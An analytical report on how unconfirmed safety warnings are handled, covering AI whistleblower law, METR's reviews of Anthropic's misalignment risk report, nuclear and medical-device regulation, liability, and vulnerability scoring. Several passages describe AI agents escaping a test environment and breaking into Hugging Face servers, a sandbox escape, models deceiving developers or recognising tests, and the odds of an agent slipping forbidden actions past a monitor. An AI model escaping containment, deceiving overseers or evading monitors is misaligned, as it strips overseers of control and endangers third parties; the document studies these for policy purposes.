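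All six reports describe something a model had already done. An employee who calculates that next month's training run will teach a model to hide its mistakes has no incident to report, so the publication targets would do little to help them. OpenAI could extend the framework by publishing such predictions after the training run, along with what happened. This would also show how often its staff's warnings come true.

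### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but did not explain what the three had done.

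Part of the dispute is about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and said he had received no further details.

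Balesni had worked with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

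Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a rule on confidential information because he thinks an evaluator needs to know something. To judge, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages to METR, and how OpenAI had treated others who shared similar material. If Korbak received no explanation beyond the one he described, his former colleagues can't easily tell which messages are safe to send, and the cautious ones will send fewer. Staff at OceanGate, the submersible company, similarly learned to keep quiet after the company punished people who complained.

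OpenAI has good reason to control what its staff tell evaluators, since an evaluator may also work with its competitors. It could protect its secrets by agreeing in advance on a list of what staff must not share, such as model weights and customers' data, and letting them discuss everything else.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews companies' own arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers dangers that have not led to a catastrophe, so much of its evidence is indirect. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models probably can't do much harm without being noticed, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely," and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm even then. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong,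 for example because models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or because their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that this was an increase from "very low" in the previous report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, METR, 20 October 2026) gave the reviewers' best guess that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher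 risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for agreeing matters because a model's limited ability is temporary. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe requires a model to have hidden harmful aims (10%), to be able to act on them unnoticed (2%), and to get past the remaining safeguards (50%). The combined chance is 0.1%. If a more capable model has a 20% chance of being able to act unnoticed, the combined chance rises to 1%, even though its aims and the safeguards are no worse. An assessment that relies on models being unable to act unnoticed therefore needs to be repeated for each new model.

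Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reader can still want different terms, because a company is most likely to veto the review that matters most.

METR had better access for its next review, which covered Anthropic's section on AI that automates research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already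 crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set.

In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's conclusion separately from the argument for it. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a small survey of its staff in which it counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if the survey had been the only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

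A company that receives a theoretical report could make the same two judgements. An analyst might write that the email assistant is probably safe this month but that the company's tests don't show that it is. A single verdict of "valid" or "invalid" would leave out the second judgement, which the company could use to decide what to test next.

### What whistleblower law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of law. California's general statute, for example, requires a reasonable belief that the employer has broken a law or regulation. Many AI hazards break no law, so an employee who reports one may have no protection.

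California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further for companies that train the largest AI models. It protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to be right, and nobody needs to have suffered harm. (Reports of violations of SB 53 itself are also protected.)

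The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. Offensive pictures like those Jones reported would not qualify.

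The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee who made the report monthly updates, and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly. A monthly update would have helped Donald Hallman, who waited seven months at Babcock & Wilcox for an answer about the emergency pumps.

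The table compares SB 53 with the European rules and a US bill.

| Law | What the person must reasonably believe | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has violated SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | The information is true and concerns an actual or likely breach of the rules | Applies to the AI Act from August 2026 |
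| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | The company has broken federal law, failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or left its AI technology open to theft | Bill introduced in May 2025 |

The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It covers only reports of breaches, but a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. A person may go public if the authorities don't act within the deadline, usually three months, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

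The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and staff can send questions back through an encrypted inbox. The inbox is especially useful for theoretical reports, because staff may need to ask about their assumptions.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the US bill with support from both parties, and Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a version in the House. The bill would cover contractors and former employees, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. A worker whose employer retaliated could seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

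### One report under the three laws

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California is responsible for monitoring its research agents. Tests show that the monitor misses one forbidden action in 100. She calculates that if an agent tried 300 times and each attempt was independent, it would have a 95% chance of getting at least one action past the monitor. An agent with access to the company's network could then copy itself outside it and attack other computers. No agent has tried this, so her report is at level 2.

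The employee meets SB 53's first requirements. Her job is to manage this risk, and she has reasonable cause for her belief because she used the company's own measurements. The danger is also specific, since she has named the system, the weakness and how an agent could use it.

It is harder to decide whether the danger is substantial. US law for federal employees uses nearly the same words. An appeals court applied it in a 2008 case about the dismissed chief of the US Park Police, and considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A California court wouldn't have to follow that decision, but the engineer should prepare for the same questions. Her 95% assumes that an agent makes 300 attempts. If she thinks there is a 2% chance of that in the next year, the chance of at least one missed action is about 1.9%. She must still explain how one missed action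 could lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If she only argues that an agent might read some confidential files, she will probably fail the test.

In Europe she would have to connect the danger to a breach of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so she would have a good case if the company had never examined the monitor's error rate, but a weaker one if it had examined the rate and reasonably disagreed with her. The US bill would cover her report more easily, but only after the company had failed to respond properly.

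SB 53's protection also depends on whom an employee tells. It covers reports to her manager or the attorney general, but its list of recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The law may therefore offer little help to someone in Korbak's position, even if the information concerned a catastrophic risk.

### Wide protection and confidentiality

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, while many AI risks are still unregulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted protection for people who go public after these channels fail, but agreed that staff should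 avoid revealing trade secrets unnecessarily.

A month earlier, Vox had reported that former OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and released them from those terms. Such agreements suppress theoretical warnings in particular, because the usual exception for reporting proof of a crime to the police does not cover a warning based on a calculation.

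US trade secret law has a similar gap. It gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer's test results could be a trade secret, and the immunity doesn't cover her if she suspects no violation. SB 53 bars her employer from enforcing a contract to stop her report only if the report is protected, so she needs to be fairly sure it qualifies before she sends it.

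Companies have good reasons to resist a general right to publish. Attackers, and perhaps future models, can learn from a report where a monitor is weak. The evidence in a report may include customers' conversations or details that would help someone steal a model. A worker who expects to lose his job could also file a speculative warning to make the dismissal look like retaliation, and AI tools make such warnings easy to write.

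These reasons are strongest against publication and much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator that can keep secrets and has staff who can understand the calculation. SB 53 also limits the problem of tactical reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company can still win by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

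Legal protection for a warning could depend on who receives it. People who report to a regulator or an approved evaluator could be protected if they reasonably believe there is a serious danger, even if they can't show a violation or a threat to 50 lives. To be protected when they publish a warning, they could need stronger evidence or proof that the confidential channels had failed. Evaluators would have to meet security standards before receiving such reports, and companies would know in advance which disclosures to evaluators the law protects.

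## What makes a regulator act before harm occurs

A regulator can order a repair that a company would rather postpone, but many regulators wait for an injury or a broken rule. OSHA, for example, could ask only whether OceanGate had illegally punished David Lochridge, not whether the Titan's hull was safe. By contrast, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has run a generic issues programme since 1976 for dangers that could affect several plants, and it accepts warnings supported only by argument or calculation.

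### The generic issues programme

Anyone may propose an issue, using a form on the NRC's website. The NRC's *Generic Issues Program* (2015) sets out three stages.

1. Screening (9 to 18 months). Staff and then a review panel check the proposal against seven criteria.
2. Assessment (one to three years). A team estimates the risk and considers what the NRC could do about it.
3. Implementation (five to ten years). The NRC chooses a remedy, such as a new rule or an order. The plants carry it out and inspectors check the work.

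An issue that passes through all three stages on schedule therefore takes about seven to 14 years. To make such a wait acceptable, the NRC first asks whether the danger is immediate. If it isn't, the responsible office must write a "justification for ongoing operation," which explains why the plants can keep running without repairs while the NRC studies the issue. Staff review this document each time the issue moves forward. Under the same rule, an AI company with a theoretical report waiting in its queue would have to explain why customers could safely keep using the product in the meantime.

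To pass screening, an issue must meet all seven criteria:

- It affects public health and safety, security or the environment.
- It applies to at least two facilities or licence holders.
- No other NRC programme or rule is already dealing with it.
- A new or revised regulation, policy or guidance could resolve it.
- Staff can determine the risk without long-term study or experimental research.
- It is well defined, discrete and technical.
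- Resolving it may require licence holders to do something.

None of the criteria requires a demonstration. The NRC's *Issue 204* adds that the screening panel needs to find only a reasonable possibility that an issue meets them. But the fifth criterion would exclude many theoretical reports about AI. If someone argues that a training method will teach models to hide their mistakes, showing how large the risk is may take years of experiments. The NRC can pass such an issue to its researchers, but the issue then leaves the programme and is no longer subject to its timetable.

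The programme is also small. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Screening and Assessment of Proposed Generic Issues* (2019) examined the six issues proposed between October 2014 and January 2018, or about two a year. The NRC closed five for failing the criteria. The first check took between 11 and 198 days, and three of the six missed the 60-day target. The remaining issue concerned explosive electrical faults in parts containing aluminium, and its assessment included laboratory tests. Few outsiders could have arranged those tests, so the programme did the testing that a bug bounty usually leaves to the reporter.

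The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* lists no generic issues between April and September 2025. An AI regulator could receive more reports in a day than the NRC received in those three years, and could not convene a panel for each one.

### Safety benefit per dollar

The NRC once had many more issues to sort. The accident at Three Mile Island raised so many new ones that the staff replaced a points system they considered too subjective. The NRC's *Appendix G* describes the method they used from 1983 to 1999, when the programme processed about 836 issues. For each issue, they calculated

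R = C / (N × F × T × D).

C is the cost of the remedy for all plants, N is the number of reactors, and T is their average remaining life in years. F is how much the remedy would reduce the yearly chance of an accident at each reactor. D is the radiation dose the public would receive in an accident, in person-rem (if 100 people each receive 10 rem, the dose is 1,000 person-rem). R is therefore the price of preventing one person-rem.

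Suppose a remedy costs $12 million in total for 20 reactors that each have 20 years of operation left. It reduces each reactor's annual chance of an accident by 1 in 50,000, and an accident would expose the public to one million person-rem. The remedy would prevent an expected 8,000 person-rem, at $1,500 per person-rem.

The staff then ranked the issue by the size of the risk and by whether R was below a limit, which the NRC raised from $1,000 to $2,000 in 1995.

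| Reduction in the yearly chance of core damage at each reactor | R below $2,000 | R above $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | High | High |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | High | Medium |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Medium | Low |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Low | Drop |
| Less than 1 in 10 million | Drop | Drop |

The example ranks as high. If the remedy cost $20 million, R would be $2,500 and the rank would be medium.

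The NRC admitted that the method was "neither rigorous nor precise." It used only four ranks, each covering a wide range of risk, because the estimates were rough. When the staff were in serious doubt, they generally gave an issue the highest rank it could reasonably have. A bug bounty that closes unconfirmed reports does the opposite, counting doubt against the report.

### Dams upstream of nuclear plants

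The dispute over dams shows that even a programme designed for theoretical reports can be slow to process them. The Oconee plant in South Carolina has three reactors downstream from the Jocassee Dam, but its original safety case did not consider a dam failure. *Dam Failures and Flooding at US Nuclear Plants* (Wright, 2012) reports that the plant's owner, Duke Energy, found that the flood could cut off power and safety equipment and damage all three reactor cores within eight or nine hours.

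| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | Duke has told the NRC about the hazard by this date |
| July 2010 | An NRC branch chief, Lois James, sends her superiors a memo on dam failures |
| August 2010 | The programme accepts the proposed issue |
| March 2011 | A tsunami floods Fukushima Daiichi |
| July 2011 | Staff finish the screening analysis and recommend further evaluation |
| February 2012 | The NRC formally names it Generic Issue 204 |
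| March 2012 | The NRC skips the assessment stage and asks every operating plant to recalculate its flood risk |
| September 2020 | The NRC closes the issue |

PEER's *Six Reactors Highly Vulnerable to Dam-Induced Inundation* describes James's memo, which rated six reactors as highly vulnerable. The screening analysis found no immediate safety concern, but it identified weaknesses that were visible before any dam failed. The flood plan at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska called for workers to stack sandbags on top of the floodgates, but NRC inspectors had found that the gates were too narrow to support enough sandbags to hold back four feet of water.

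*Closure Recommendation for Generic Issue 204* (Nieh, 2020) explains that the NRC folded the issue into its response to Fukushima. Each plant recalculated its flood levels with modern methods and decided whether it needed temporary protection, and the NRC inspected any such protection. Six sites had to fully assess how they would cope with flooding. The NRC concluded that none needed further regulatory action, though many had made voluntary improvements. It had also considered a general requirement to prepare for the new flood estimates, but the commissioners removed that requirement in 2019 because it did not meet their test for imposing new costs on existing plants.

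Critics attacked the NRC's secrecy and slow pace. In 2012, Richard Perkins, who led the writing of the screening report, accused the NRC of blacking out passages to hide how long it had known about the danger. An NRC spokesman said the agency had coordinated the redactions with other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security (HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims*). In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Dashbored*, Lochbaum (2018) pointed out that only 13.1% of the affected reactors had made their fixes. He also cited an older problem that the NRC had meant to resolve by 2001, debris that could block emergency pumps. Fewer than half of the reactors affected by that problem had made the fixes by 2018.

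Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, disputed the NRC's decision to lower its estimate of how high Oconee's flood barrier needed to be. He took his objections to the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2017) judged the NRC's findings reasonable but wrote that Criscione and the experts who supported him had raised "serious concerns," and it urged the NRC to use their expertise.

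Some of this disagreement came from different estimates of the chance of dam failure. Wright reports that the NRC's estimate for a dam like Jocassee was 20 times as high as Duke's. In the old ranking system, a factor of 20 would usually have moved an issue up at least one row. No dam failed, but that is weak evidence about who was right, because a failure in any one decade was unlikely even by the NRC's higher estimate.

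The NRC took ten years from acceptance to closure, which is within its own targets, so the complaint is that the targets themselves are too slow for a danger Duke had described in the 1990s. The case does not show how fast the NRC would have acted without an accident, because it accepted the issue before Fukushima but wrote to the plants only afterwards.

### St. Jude's pacemakers and the investor who bet against them

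In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that attackers could drain the batteries of St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and defibrillators, or make the devices malfunction, through Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that sends data to the patient's doctor. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. MedSec, the security company that had found the flaws, took them to Muddy Waters instead of St. Jude, and its pay depended partly on how the bet turned out.

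The shares fell about 5% that day. St. Jude called the report false and misleading and sued both companies for defamation. It had its own financial interest in the outcome, because Abbott had agreed to buy it for $25 billion.

Within a week, researchers at the University of Michigan found that error messages Muddy Waters had presented as evidence of a crashed device also appeared when a working device wasn't properly connected. This weakened one piece of evidence but did not show that the devices were secure. In October, a security company that Muddy Waters had hired for the lawsuit said it had confirmed the attacks.

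The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settled much of the dispute on 9 January 2017 by confirming that an intruder could alter the transmitter and use it to drain a device's battery or deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. It knew of no patients harmed this way and advised patients to keep using the transmitter. St. Jude released a patch for it the same day. In April the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude. The agency criticised St. Jude for failing to include the findings of a 2014 outside security assessment in its own risk ratings.

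In August 2017 the FDA approved an update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Past experience suggested that 0.003% of devices would stop working completely during such an update, or about 14 if every patient received it. A regulator that ordered an update like this because of a false claim could therefore injure people.

Muddy Waters had a reason to exaggerate and to publish before patients had a patch, but it also had reasons to be accurate, since a false report could lose it money and expose it to a lawsuit. The FDA can use the firm's motive to decide which parts of the report to check most carefully, such as how often the attack failed or which devices the researchers left out. The motive does not affect whether an attack works when the FDA's own engineers run it.

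Motive matters more when a report is theoretical, because the regulator may rely on figures that the reporter chose. The regulator can still replace those figures with its own or ask a disinterested expert to do so, as the Michigan researchers did without being asked. It should also require reporters to disclose any financial interest, and examine the company's denial as carefully as the report. If publishing early put patients at risk, the regulator can deal with that separately, because ignoring the report to punish the reporter would leave the same patients exposed.

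### What companies must report by law

The FDA could investigate St. Jude before anyone was hurt, but most of the new reporting duties for software and AI start only after an attack or accident.

| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe security incident | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | September 2026 |
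| EU AI Act, most capable general models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, sooner for deaths | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | January 2027 |

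An amendment of July 2026 set the two dates for high-risk systems, postponing the original ones. The state laws could also change. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not cancel those laws, because only Congress or a court could do that.

A theoretical report can't trigger any of the duties in the table. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious person has exploited the vulnerability, so even a working demonstration on the real product is not enough. A "serious incident" under the AI Act must have led to harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

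SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require an injury, a death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was injured. KQED notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. SB 53 therefore probably did not require OpenAI to report even this attack.

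Other duties begin earlier, and a theoretical report can trigger some of them:

- From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk, whether or not anyone has exploited them. It covers products such as apps and connected devices, but a chatbot offered only as a website may fall outside it.
- The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks already applies, and a sound calculation could show that a developer's earlier assessment was wrong.
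- A panel of independent scientists can send the EU's AI Office a formal alert if it has reason to suspect that a general model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. It has to give reasons, but nobody needs to have suffered harm.
- SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

All of these duties except the panel's alert leave the company to judge whether a report matters. US nuclear law is stricter. A supplier that finds a departure from specifications in a safety part normally has 60 days to evaluate it, and must tell the NRC if the defect could create a substantial safety hazard. An AI law could also require notification of possible harm, for example by requiring a developer to notify the regulator if, after 60 days, its own analysis cannot rule out a serious failure.

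The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a separate category for AI hazards, which it defines as events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Governments can use the category to count warnings separately from accidents, but it creates no legal duty.

Sorting cases into accidents and warnings is harder than defining the two categories. The OECD's public monitor uses AI to label news stories, though the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. One entry, *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files*, concerns researchers who found a way for Anthropic's agent to leave its isolated environment and read a user's files. The summary describes no theft, but the AI labeled the case "a realized security incident." A government that relied on such labels would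 overcount accidents and undercount warnings.

### How a report affects liability

A company that has no duty to pass on a report may still pay for ignoring it. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care against harm that it could have foreseen. The US judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

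B < P × L.

Suppose a company could isolate its research agents better for $2 million, and an escape would cause $500 million of damage. If the company reasonably puts the chance of an escape at 0.1%, the expected loss is $0.5 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so it can skip it. Then an engineer calculates that the chance is 2% and tells the company. The expected loss is now $10 million, and if the company does nothing, the engineer's message could become the main evidence against it. But if the company tests the calculation and finds that other controls cut the chance to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $1 million, and the record of that test would be its best defence.

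Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and receiving a report doesn't by itself make harm foreseeable. A report that named the weak point and stated its assumptions would change a reasonable estimate of the risk more than a vague message that "your agents could escape," which would change it very little.

State officials already rely on warnings in this way. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, its attorney general said the company had "ignored internal and external safety warnings," according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state still has to prove what the warnings contained and who read them.

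### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California's suit against OpenAI concerns more directly what the company should have foreseen. California sued on 16 November, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Other states had acted first. In August a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI. According to their letter, the agent got out through a software vulnerability and the intrusion lasted several days (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then issued a subpoena, alleging a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards."

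OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot." Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the break-in surprised company officials and that OpenAI promised to slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI treats the attack itself as the warning, while California argues that the company should have seen the danger beforehand.

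OpenAI had set its models the task of hacking, so it could expect that any model that escaped would know how to attack other computers. But it is easier to foresee that a model might escape than that it would break into a particular company to look for test answers. Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which would help California. California's case would be much easier to prove if somebody at OpenAI had received a report describing the weak point in the test environment. A written analysis showing why OpenAI had reasonably considered the environment safe would help the defence.

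### Why companies avoid written records

A report gives a company a reason to investigate, but also to put as little as possible in writing. Lawyers may advise engineers to discuss the report by phone or to send every analysis through the legal department, where it may stay confidential. Some US technology companies have told engineers not to read other companies' patents, because a court can triple the damages for knowing infringement.

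St. Jude's case shows why a company might be tempted to avoid security assessments. The FDA's warning letter cited one that St. Jude had commissioned in 2014. A competitor that had never paid for an assessment would have given the FDA less to cite, even if its devices were no safer.

Courts can treat a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This is hard to prove, since a company that avoids writing things down also leaves little evidence of its reasons. People who report a vulnerability can make ignorance harder to claim by sending a copy of the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which keeps a dated record that the company can't delete.

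### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would reduce legal risk for companies that record and answer reports. US evidence law already generally bars a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. The rule doesn't cover warnings and analyses from before the accident, which are the records companies fear most.

In December 2016, during the St. Jude dispute, the FDA published guidance that rewarded medical device makers for fixing security flaws quickly. A maker normally has to file a formal report when it corrects a dangerous flaw. The FDA said it did not intend to enforce this requirement for a security flaw if nobody had died or suffered serious harm and the maker told customers and planned a remedy within 30 days, released a fix within 60, and belonged to a group that shares information about vulnerabilities. This approach suits flaws that a company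 can patch in two months, but many AI flaws have no patch.

Under a 2005 American law, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved patient safety organisation, and an injured patient usually can't use that analysis in court. The patient can still use the medical records. An AI law could similarly keep the original report, its date and the company's test results available to courts, while protecting the engineers' discussion of what went wrong. Engineers could then write frankly, but victims would lose some of the most revealing evidence.

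A milder option would reduce only fines and punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, and leave victims' compensation unchanged. To qualify, a company might have to log each report when it arrives, give a reasoned answer by a deadline, and let the regulator inspect the log. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so protection from them would hardly influence a company the size of OpenAI, but protection from punitive damages might. A company should lose the protection if no competent engineer could have believed its answer, since AI tools can now write a plausible reply to any report in seconds.

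## Scoring a report that nobody has confirmed

A company that promises a reasoned answer to every report still has to decide which reports to examine first. Security teams often rank flaws with one of three published methods. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it, and SSVC recommends how urgently to act. All three are mainly for deciding which known flaws to fix first, and none estimates how likely an unconfirmed report is to be true.

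For example, the researcher's level 2 report about the email assistant gives a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 planted commands will succeed.

### CVSS and the severity of an unproven flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, scores flaws from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst first records how an attack would work and what damage it would do. For the email assistant, the analyst could record that the attacker works over the internet, needs no account and can steal confidential files, but may have to try many times. These answers give a score of about 8.2, which counts as high.

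Customers can then adjust the score for exploit maturity, which has three main values: "Attacked," "Proof-of-Concept" and "Unreported." If nobody fills in this field, the formula uses the worst case, "Attacked." An analyst who looks for attacks and public demonstrations and finds none chooses "Unreported," and the score drops to about 4.6, or medium. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* collects definitions from older versions, in which the lowest value applied when no exploit code was available or "an exploit is theoretical."

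The score can fall even further at the first step, where FIRST tells analysts to count only damage that they are "confident an attacker is able to achieve." An analyst who doubts the researcher's calculation could therefore enter no damage, which gives a score of zero. The same report can score 8.2, 4.6 or 0, depending on how the analyst treats the missing evidence.

Earlier versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System recorded doubts about whether a flaw exists separately. CERT/CC's *Report Confidence* lists the three possible values as unknown, reasonable and confirmed. The lowest, unknown, reduced a version 3 score by only 8%. FIRST retired this measure in version 4.0, according to its overview page, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*. Analysts now have no standard way to record that a flaw would be severe but may not exist.

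Analysts also make mistakes with flaws that are fully documented. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 73 people rated 30 vulnerabilities. Those with security knowledge were 30% to 60% less likely to make an error than untrained participants. *Ties at the Top* (2026) cites other research in which different evaluators gave inconsistent scores, and recommends recording who supplied each score.

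### EPSS and the chance of an attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes new estimates daily from a machine-learning model that considers, among other things, the vendor, the flaw's age and description, and any public attack code. In June 2026, Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version that scores every published entry in the CVE register, more than 318,000 in total. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1, the new version reached 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous one. Empirical Security, which builds the model, ran this test itself.

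EPSS scores only published CVE entries, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), so the email assistant's flaw gets no score. A CVE entry might not help much. The model learns from attacks that security sensors detect, which favours familiar kinds of attack, and a command planted in an ordinary email may not set off any sensor. EPSS also looks only 30 days ahead, so a flaw that attackers will need a year to work out should get a low score today.

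EPSS has weaknesses even for the flaws it covers. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring methods on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed over four months, and found that the methods agreed very little. Among vulnerabilities that CISA later listed as exploited, it found that fewer than 20% had an EPSS score above 50% at any point before the listing. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) says EPSS has "known inaccurate values."

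The 50% test is harsh because attackers use only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities. A flaw with a 10% chance of attack can still deserve attention before most others. The more serious limit for theoretical reports is that EPSS cannot rank a flaw until somebody has accepted and published it.

### SSVC and the missing "unknown"

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version that CISA (2022) published for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, the analyst answers four questions:

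- Has anyone exploited the flaw? ("None," "public proof of concept" or "active.")
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- How badly would it affect essential services and the public?

The answers lead to one of four recommendations. "Track" and "Track*" both mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, but "Track*" also calls for closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means as soon as possible.

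An attacker can easily automate sending 1,000 emails, and stealing some files gives partial control. The table shows the possible results for the email assistant's flaw. The last row applies if, for example, a hospital depends on the assistant for essential work.

| Method | No public demonstration | Public demonstration | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | about 4.6 | about 6.9 | about 8.2 |
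| EPSS | no score | no score without a CVE entry | no score without a CVE entry |
| SSVC, medium effect on the public | Track | Track | Attend |
| SSVC, high effect on the public | Attend | Attend | Act |

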